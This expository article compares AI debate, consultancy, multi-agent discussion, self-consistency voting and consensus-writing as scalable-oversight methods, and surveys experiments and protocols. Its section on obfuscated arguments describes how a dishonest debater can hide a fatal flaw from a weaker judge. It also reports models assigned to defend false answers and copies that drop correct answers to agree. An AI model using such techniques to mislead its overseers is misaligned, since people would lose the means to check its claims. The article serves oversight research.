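# Cooperative AI deliberation and consensus-finding as alternatives to adversarial AI debate

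## Adversarial debate, consultancy, discussion and voting defined

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI models, usually large language models, argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge, and one model's gain is the other's loss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models whose answers people cannot easily check. Other procedures use several models, or several answers, without setting the models against each other. Models can read each other's work and revise their own, or they can answer separately and have the final answer chosen by vote. A model can also draft a statement that people with different opinions are all willing to endorse, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does. Researchers call these procedures discussion, deliberation, collaboration and, confusingly, debate.

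Much of the interest in these methods comes from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) frames it as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Developers train current models partly on people's judgments of their outputs, which works only while people can tell a good output from a bad one.

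One example can illustrate nearly all the procedures. A chemist treats (S)-2-bromopropanoic acid, a molecule that comes in left-handed and right-handed forms, with dilute sodium hydroxide and silver oxide, and an OH group replaces the bromine. The judge must decide whether the product has the same handedness as the starting material. Model A says it does, and model B says it has the opposite handedness. A is right, but the judge, who might be a person with a year of chemistry or a smaller language model, remembers a textbook rule that favours B: the incoming group attacks from the back and the molecule flips, like an umbrella in the wind. In this reaction, a neighbouring part of the molecule, the carboxylate group, attacks first and flips it once, then water or hydroxide flips it back to its original handedness. Whether the carboxylate takes part is the crux, the step that decides the disagreement.

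### Adversarial debate and its rewards

In the 2018 version of debate, both agents see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent's only objective is to maximise its chance of winning. The debate is mainly a way to shape training. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

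Later experiments fixed the sides in advance. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, assign each debater one of two answers and have both write at the same time, so each can reply only to the other's earlier rounds. In their interactive variant, the judge can question either side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also study an "open" debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other defends the remaining answer.

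On the chemistry question, B describes the back-side attack and A responds with the carboxylate step. B then has to find a flaw in that step, or at least something that sounds like one, because the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding.

Suppose the judge ends up giving probability *r* to A's answer, and A receives a reward of *r* while B receives 1 − *r*. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each gives *r* − ½ and ½ − *r*, which add up to zero. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses this zero-sum form, u₂ = −u₁, to formalise debate. Subtracting a fixed amount from a player's reward never changes which move is best for that player, so the two forms give the debaters the same incentives. In both, no move can leave both debaters better off. If A's point about the carboxylate raises the judge's probability for A's answer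 from 0.4 to 0.7, A gains 0.3 and B loses 0.3, so B has no incentive to concede the point, however sound it is.

Some schemes called debate are only roughly constant-sum. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 50%, both debaters score −1. If the judge ends at 90% for A, A scores about −0.15 and B about −3.32, so their total falls from −2 to about −3.47. Debaters who try to maximize their average score, as the experimenters asked them to, would therefore both prefer a judge who stays at 50% to an equal chance of the judge ending at 90% for either debater. They still argue for opposing answers, but they share an interest in keeping the judge undecided, which a constant-sum reward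 would not give them.

The judge also received a score, equal to the logarithm of the probability it placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge does best by reporting the probability it actually believes and stopping when another round no longer seems worth the 0.05 penalty.

### Consultancy, single and double

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer. The judge asks questions, ends the session when ready, and decides. The experimenters choose the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. They also let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, to keep the total amount of argument equal.

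In consultancy, the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This is meant to imitate a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound right. Consultancy simulates the worst version of this problem, in which the model actively argues for a falsehood. On the chemistry question, half the time the judge hears a fluent case for the umbrella rule, which the judge was already inclined to believe, and the consultant has no reason to mention the carboxylate.

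In a milder form, open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes is correct. This is closer to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

In double consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, and neither sees what the other wrote. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses this procedure, showing the judge both sets of speeches together and asking for one verdict. Debaters in that paper also write their opening speeches without seeing the opponent's, so the procedures differ in the second speech, where a debater can answer the opponent and a consultant can only add to its own case. Comparing the two therefore gives a measure of the value of rebuttal. In the chemistry example,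 the judge sees the one-flip and two-flip stories side by side, but consultant A, who may guess what B will argue, cannot answer what B actually wrote.

The details of consultancy vary between papers, which matters when comparing results. Arnesen and colleagues train their consultants to persuade the judge alone and use the double format only for evaluation. They also define an "ensembled" consultancy, in which the judge scores the two cases in separate sessions and the experimenters average the scores. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by contrast, two consultants each produce and defend their own answer, which may be the same, and the judge gives a separate verdict on each consultant.

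### Discussion and voting

Multi-agent discussion has no opposing sides and usually no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answer the question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers with a prompt such as "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response", and this step repeats for a set number of rounds. Most of the paper's experiments use three copies and two rounds.

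Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formalize this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Let gᵢᵗ be the response of model *i* in round *t*. The first response, gᵢ⁰, depends only on the question. Every later gᵢᵗ depends on the question, the model's own previous response gᵢᵗ⁻¹, and the previous responses gⱼᵗ⁻¹ of all the other models. After the last round, the most common answer wins. A and B alone could tie, so the chemistry question needs at least a third model, C. If A mentions the carboxylate in the first round, B and C receive that response in the next round and may change their answers. A also receives their responses, and may switch to their answer if both confidently describe the umbrella rule.

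The models in this procedure earn nothing for being right. Their shared goal exists only in the wording of the prompt, and that wording can point at different things. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, distinguish three objectives for a pair of models:

- Competing: each model's utility is the probability that the judge picks its answer.
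- Seeking consensus: both models have the same utility, the probability that their two answers match.
- Collaborating: a message is worth the information it adds about the correct answer, beyond what the judge and the transcript already had. (Formally, this is the conditional mutual information between the message and the answer.)

These utilities idealise the prompts' instructions, but they show how much agreeing differs from informing the judge. If A abandons the carboxylate and adopts B's answer, a consensus-seeking pair has reached its goal even though the answer is wrong. For a collaborating pair, A's remark is valuable because it gives the judge new information, whether or not it persuades B. In the broad sense, a cooperative protocol is any procedure in which the models are instructed to find the right answer together or rewarded for doing so, and some of these protocols still have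 a judge.

Voting is discussion without the reading and revising. The best-known version uses only one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompt a model to reason step by step, sample many separate attempts at the same question, discard the reasoning and keep the most common final answer. With *m* attempts and final answers a₁ to aₘ, self-consistency returns the answer *a* that maximises the number of attempts with aᵢ = *a*. Their main experiments sample 40 attempts. If 29 of model B's 40 attempts end in "the opposite" and 11 in "the same", the procedure returns "the opposite" and ignores any reasoning about carboxylates in the other 11. The model makes each attempt without seeing the others, and there is no judge to persuade. A program must be able to match the answers against each other, so Wang and colleagues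 limit the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, though they think it could extend to free text given a good test of whether two texts agree.

### Writing a statement that people can endorse

The chemistry question is a poor fit for consensus-writing. If asked for a sentence they can both accept, A and B may well write "the outcome depends on whether the carboxylate takes part", which is true but doesn't help the examiner mark the answer.

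Suppose instead that the chemists in a department disagree about whether the first-year course should teach this exception. Each writes down an opinion. A model is told to draft a group statement, a text that the members can jointly endorse. They say how far they accept the draft and what they object to, and the model revises it. The members then decide whether the result represents their views, with no weaker judge to rule on it and no answer key to check it against.

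### Two meanings of "debate"

The word "debate" in a paper's title can refer to either of two projects. In the first, a weaker judge uses debate to supervise stronger models, and success is measured by whether the judge reaches the right conclusion. In the second, several models exchange answers to produce a better one, and success is measured by the accuracy of the group's final answer. Wynn and colleagues note that the second project is also called "multi-agent deliberation". Du and colleagues call their procedure "multiagent debate", although none of its participants has a side to defend.

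Kenton and colleagues say explicitly that their work belongs to the first project, which is why they concentrate on judges weaker than the debaters. A finding from one project may not apply to the other. For example, if three equally strong models gain nothing from talking to each other, their discussion might still help a first-year student.

### Kinds of dialogue

Philosophers of argument have older terms for some of these ideas. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by their starting situation, each participant's goal, and the purpose of the dialogue as a whole. Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* describes these types, four of which are relevant here.

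Persuasion starts from a conflict of opinions. Each party tries to win the other over, and the exchange is meant to resolve or clarify the issue. Inquiry starts from a need for proof, and the participants work together to establish that a statement is true, that it is false, or that there isn't enough evidence to say. Deliberation starts from a practical choice, and the participants look for a course of action that suits the group. Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests. Each party tries to get what it most wants, and the aim is a settlement that both can accept.

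Adversarial debate is persuasion, as Chen and colleagues also classify it, though with a twist: the debaters are trying to convince a third party and have no need to convince each other. The common-law trial, which Walton treats as a species of persuasion dialogue, is the closest match. Persuasion in his sense has competing individual goals and a common purpose at the same time, and AI debate is a bet that pursuing the first will serve the second. (It is a bet that philosophers critical of adversarial argument would decline.)

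Discussion among models resembles a loose form of inquiry. In strict inquiry, a statement once accepted stays accepted until the end, whereas the models may retract anything they said a round earlier. A prompt that pushes for agreement can also move the discussion closer to negotiation, with the models compromising when they should be checking claims. Walton calls a change in the type of dialogue mid-conversation a dialectical shift, and he considers it illicit when the new type interferes with the old one.

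| Procedure | What the speakers are after | Who decides | Nearest type of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debate | Winning over the judge against an opponent | The judge | Persuasion before a third party |
| Consultancy | Winning over the judge, unopposed | The judge | Persuasion |
| Double consultancy | The same, once for each answer | The judge | Two separate persuasion dialogues |
| Multi-agent discussion | The right answer, or agreement | Usually a count of final answers | Inquiry |
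| Self-consistency | Nothing: the attempts never meet | A count of final answers | None |
| Consensus-writing | Wording the group can endorse | The group's members | Deliberation, or negotiation where interests conflict |

The last row is the least settled. Walton distinguishes deliberation from negotiation by whether participants share their information and preferences, and whether they will give up some of their own interests for the group's. A drafting procedure cannot guarantee that participants will do either.

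### Three different jobs

People ask these procedures to do three things, and each has its own test of success.

One task is to find an answer that somebody can check, such as the handedness of a molecule. Discussion and voting are alternative methods for this task. They are compared by their accuracy against an answer key, preferably at a matched budget, where each method may use the same number of model calls or the same amount of text.

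Another purpose is to help a weaker judge. Debate and consultancy were designed for this, and some cooperative protocols attempt it too. These methods are meant for questions whose answers the judge can't look up, but experimenters need to know the answers to score the judge. The experiments therefore use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debaters have read a short story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Kenton and colleagues add tasks in which everyone sees the same material but the judge is a weaker model. These include graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, reduced to the correct answer and one wrong one. This second arrangement is closer to the chemistry example, where the judge could read the whole question and still get it wrong.

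The remaining task is to find wording that people who disagree can accept. The first-year course has no answer key for judging a statement, so a statement is usually judged by how many members endorse it and how strongly. Endorsements are easy to count, but a vague statement can receive many of them.

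## The case for adversarial debate over a single adviser

Irving and colleagues designed debate to help a weaker judge, and they motivate it by comparing tasks that are progressively harder to supervise. A model can learn some tasks by imitating a person's demonstrations. It can learn others, like making a robot do a backflip, from the ratings of a person who can't perform them. For harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point it out, but the person may not be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the first system needs a chance to answer the criticism. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a statement the person can judge.

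### Why an opponent should help

The proposal rests on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. The reasoning is that a false answer has to be consistent with everything else the judge might learn, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest player says a thin rectangle in the picture contains the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit to an eye there, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass, and the green is a blade of grass. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each claim he adds to defend the lie implies others that must also match the picture.

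A lone adviser faces no such pressure. An adviser who recommends a holiday in Bali has no reason to mention that the client's passport won't arrive in time. In Irving and colleagues' version, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice raises the passport problem, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears four short statements and nothing about beaches or average temperatures, because each player picks the point most likely to win. The full case for a destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. If both players are strong, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can learn who is winning a game of Go between experts by letting them play on and counting the score.

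The drawback of this economy is that if Alice realises halfway through that Hawaii beats both places, she loses the debate by saying so, because Bali still beats her opening answer. Irving and colleagues concede that people in an ordinary discussion learn from each other as they go. They accept the rigidity because they care about the end of training, when both models should already be opening with their best answer.

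They also considered rewarding the debaters for cooperating. A trainer could reward both models whenever both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against, so the two could agree on a consistent falsehood and still get the reward. Debate relies on Bob to find Alice's errors, and he needs an incentive to look for them. This is a serious objection to any shared reward that depends on a judge who can't tell what is true. It has less force against models that are only prompted to cooperate, since they get no reward either way.

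The central claim can fail if the judge already believes the lie. In the chemistry example, B only has to repeat the umbrella rule, while A has to talk the judge out of it. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this requirement.

### The link to interactive proofs

In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. A good protocol lets the verifier accept true claims and almost never accept false ones, whatever the prover tries. Debate adds a second prover with the opposite aim.

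To see what the second prover buys, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. If H answers a question *q* alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser who offers a supporting argument *x* for H to check, it reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. Now an opponent may reply with *y*. Alice's answer stands if

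∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

or in words, if she has some argument *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the problems that need only a manageable amount of memory, however long they take.

They illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice mistakes 91 for a prime and says there are 26 primes up to 100 instead of 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. He disputes the second count, so she splits that range too, and after about seven halvings they are arguing over whether 91 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. Counting the primes up to 2ⁿ directly means checking exponentially many numbers, but the argument takes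 only about *n* halvings.

Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy, and they don't expect practical training to reach perfect play. Their one experiment was modest and used a small neural network trained to guess handwritten digits from six pixels. The network was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it didn't. Because the experiment compares debate only with random pixels, it can't show whether debate does better than a single adviser choosing the pixels.

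### Obfuscated arguments

Perfect play assumes that debaters can find any flaw, however much computation that takes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

A dishonest debater can start by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should also help his case and sound like something an honest debater would say. He argues for it, then repeats the process one level down. After enough repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected several false premises that he can use freely. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but she can only say that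 any given step has a small chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and in both cases a judge who checks a step will nearly always find it correct.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number has factors. The liar picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument. They worry more about the physics arguments, which they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

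Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only what the debater's own resources could verify. The class of problems that debate could hope to settle then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can use randomness. On Irving and colleagues' scale, that is close to what a single adviser can achieve, so the formal advantage of adding an opponent mostly disappears for large, fragile arguments. Barnes and Christiano allow that debate may still work for arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that only many flaws together could defeat them.

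### Protocols that limit obfuscation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduced the honest debater's workload. The 2018 result could require the honest debater to simulate a system for exponentially many steps. The newer protocols require only polynomially many, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many, and they also work when the system behaves randomly. In exchange, they cover a narrower class of problems, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

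*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate probabilities instead of searching for a hidden flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability, and the prover then picks one where it thinks the estimate is off. Suppose a dishonest prover presents a hundred steps, one of them wrong, without knowing which. The estimator can assign 99% to every step, and the prover has no grounds for disputing any of these estimates. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only about a 37% chance of holding.

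The guarantee holds only if the claim splits into a tree of sub-claims, with *q* sub-claims per split and *d* levels. The splits must be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the verdict. For most questions, the honest prover must also be able to support its sub-claims with the computing power it has. Wide splits can take a lot of computation, because the bound on it includes the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

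Even then, correct answers are only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Li and colleagues explain that this is a weakness because the winning reply to a dishonest strategy, though it always exists, may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it allows failures on a small fraction of them.

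Their own protocol, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a sub-claim on which to continue. One of their examples is a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she named, so he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misdescribed paper. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could overturn it. Bob might then have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him object to the split.

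Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. In the two-thirds example ρ is 4, and Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each level. Over three levels his chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a lie 99% of the time. Searching the whole tree, with 99 papers at each split, would take about 970,000 judgments. Honesty is now a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better on the same decomposition.

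These results still assume that everyone agrees in advance on a simple rule for combining the sub-claims, and they treat the human's verdict on the final sub-claim as the truth. Zhang and colleagues object that people make mistakes when they check claims.

The stability condition also rules out a very common kind of argument, the long chain in which every step must be right. If a chain has a thousand steps, an error in any one of them can break the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. Obfuscated arguments often have this shape, and the protocols exclude them. But an honest Alice also loses if her only argument is a long chain.

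An honest Bob in Li and colleagues' protocol only has to sample sub-claims at the right rates, without knowing where the lie is. A judge with a computer could in principle do this without him. Zhang and colleagues use a related idea in a protocol for a single adviser. For example, a conference organiser can test a schedule for conflicts by checking one of its J requirements at random. If there is a conflict, each check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, and the organiser accepts the schedule only after enough checks have passed. An opponent can still save a lot of time, because a Bob who knows where the lie is can go straight to it.

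### Debate against consultancy

Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 compared debate with consultancy. Their findings about particular models are out of date, but their designs still influence the argument.

Michael and colleagues tested debate mostly with people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only the short excerpts they quoted. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, which had a single consultant (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent to supply it. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because debates began in February 2023, the team developed consultancy only in June, and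 the group of debaters changed over time.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared when GPT-4 made the arguments. One reason is that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the single adviser, human judges were correct more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. They generated sixteen versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This time, debate beat consultancy with both human and language-model judges. Selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The claim about lies and refutations predicts this result, which is the most direct support for it in these experiments.

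| Experiment | Who argued | Judge | Sample | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 84% | 74% | Not run |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 78% | 80% | Not run |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | Test sets of 153 and 400 questions | 76% | 54% | 48% |
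| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 953 judgments over all procedures | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Kenton and colleagues widened the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across all the tasks.

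### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. To do better, the judge has to recognize false arguments without help, whereas in a debate one side always argues for the right answer. Ordinary advisers are rarely wrong that often. When Gemini Pro 1.5 could choose its answer, it was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images, and a judge who always believed it would have scored the same.

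Kenton and colleagues therefore compared open debates with only those consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen. On the hidden-article tasks, judges' overall accuracy was higher with the consultant. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and weaker judges were more accurate with the consultant.

The result reverses on questions the adviser gets wrong. Judges believed a mistaken adviser about as readily as a correct one. In open debate they caught far more of these mistakes, though they also rejected somewhat more correct answers.

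A hypothetical example shows how average accuracy can hide the benefit of debate. Suppose an adviser is right 84% of the time and the judge always agrees. Adding an opponent makes the judge reject 5% of the right answers, which lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and catch 30% of the wrong ones, which raises it by 4.8. If the adviser is right 97% of the time, the same rates lower accuracy by nearly 5 points and raise it by only 0.9. Debate now reduces overall accuracy, although the judge still catches 30% of the errors. Someone who just wants answers might reasonably prefer the adviser, but someone using the verdicts to train a model has more reason to want debate, because rewarding mistakes teaches the model to repeat them.

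### Hearing both sides, and hearing them reply

In debate, unlike ordinary consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the sides answer each other. If judges are more accurate with debate, the whole gain could come from hearing a second case. Arnesen and colleagues control for this with double consultancy, in which the judge hears both sides but neither side replies to the other. Their main result is that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. That result is about how training changes the arguments, so it doesn't by itself show how much the replies contribute.

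The experiments with untrained debaters suggest that replies add little. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three turns to one and found no significant change in accuracy. Their debaters normally write at the same time, so a one-turn debate contains no replies and is close to double consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions during the debate didn't help either.

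This may partly reflect how badly those models argued. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6 while people averaged 2.5. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie. Replies probably help judges more when the debaters are good at them, though these experiments don't measure how much.

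### A judge who can't see the text and a judge who knows less

The largest gains come from experiments that hide the source text from the judge. Part of debate's benefit in these experiments is that debaters can quote relevant passages the judge couldn't otherwise see. Software verifies the quotes, so the judge mainly has to compare a genuine quote with what each side says about it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Kenton and colleagues found that showing judges the article worked better than any form of debate or consultancy, even for weak judges.

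The judge in the chemistry example has all the information but lacks the skill to tell whether the umbrella rule applies, and she starts out believing the wrong answer. By contrast, Michael and colleagues' judges started 91% of debates nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, because they had no prior opinions about the plot of an unfamiliar story.

In Kenton and colleagues' text tasks without a hidden article, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no stronger than itself. They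 also suspect that developers tune models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments, so training the judges might help.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested newer models on tasks where the judge sees all the information. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, a single consultant defended its own solution, so neither setup required a model to argue against its own judgment. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all of which a program can grade.

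They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The critic raised this score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt, when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B. Scores rose mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Two other pairings, gpt-oss-20B judging gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3.5-35B, showed no measurable gain.

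The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain this split. Qwen3.5-122B solves 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge does, and the critic helped. Qwen3.5-35B solves 13.2 points more than its judge, and the critic didn't. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold:

- The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
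- The judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check.

In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique, merely recording the critic's disagreement. The chemistry judge could make the same mistake by noting that A mentions a carboxylate without checking whether a carboxylate can attack the neighbouring carbon.

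The experiment can't show how much each condition matters because it had only five pairings, and both conditions always held or failed together. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Their critic is free to agree with the proposer, so it is more like an independent reviewer than an opponent with a side to defend. The result is good evidence for adding a second model to a single adviser, but weaker evidence that the two models need to argue opposing sides.

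Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. The second is fairly easy to test by reading what the judge writes. Testing the first, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, requires a set of correctly graded answers, which may not exist for the questions where people most need help.

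## The case for discussion among models with a shared goal

Elasky and colleagues' critic helped some judges even though it was free to agree with the model it reviewed. Multi-agent discussion goes further by dropping the judge and making every model both an author and a critic. The case for it is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that missed the right step may recognise it in another model's answer.

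Du and colleagues compare the process to a student who works out the area of a triangle in two ways. The student can be more confident if the results match, and rechecks the assumptions behind each method if they differ. They call the process a "society of minds", after Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the joint product of many simple processes.

### How a discussion runs

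In most of their experiments, every participant was a copy of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Each copy answers separately, then reads the others' full responses, including their reasoning, before revising its own. The copies nearly always converge, so there is usually no need for a vote. The standard setup uses three copies and two rounds. The published transcripts count the independent answers as round 1, so each copy revises once and the process takes six model calls.

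One of the arithmetic problems was 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. Suppose that two of three copies make the same slip:

| Copy | First answer | After reading the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 − 24 = 0, which removes the last product, so 4 + 138 = 142 | 24 × 12 has to come before the subtraction, so −122 |
| 2 | The same slip, 142 | The same correction, −122 |
| 3 | 23 × 6 = 138 and 24 × 12 = 288, so 4 + 138 + 24 − 288 = −122 | Finds the slip in the other two and keeps −122 |

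A vote after the first round would return 142 by two to one. Discussion leads the copies to the right answer because copy 3 shows its working and the others can check it line by line. In the real transcript, which shows two copies, one answered −244 with no working, then read the other's calculation, redid the sum and got −122.

Du and colleagues also report a case of one copy persuading two others. Someone writes a positive integer on each face of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner labels add up to 1001, and the question asks for the sum of the faces. The three copies began with 18, 1001 and 31, and all ended with 31, which is correct. The corner labels add up to the product of three numbers, each the sum of two opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13, or 31. Few people would think of factoring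 the total this way, though the step is easy to check once someone suggests it.

Discussion can even produce a correct answer that no model started with, which a vote between their initial answers cannot do. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT correctly counted 40 minutes before the restart but then had her download only the remaining 120 GB, for a total of 120 minutes. Google's Bard worked out that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download but gave that as the total. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 to get the correct total of 160 minutes.

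The same process can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another transcript, the copies had to work out the true size of a concert audience, which Courtney had overstated by 20% when she reported 48 people. One copy correctly divided 48 by 1.2 and got 40, while the other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first copy called the other's reading of the percentage mistaken, then did the same calculation itself. Both gave 38 as their final answer. Du and colleagues describe the models as "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback made them so. When prompts encouraged each copy to trust its own solution, the copies agreed more slowly and their final answers were better.

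### What the first experiments found

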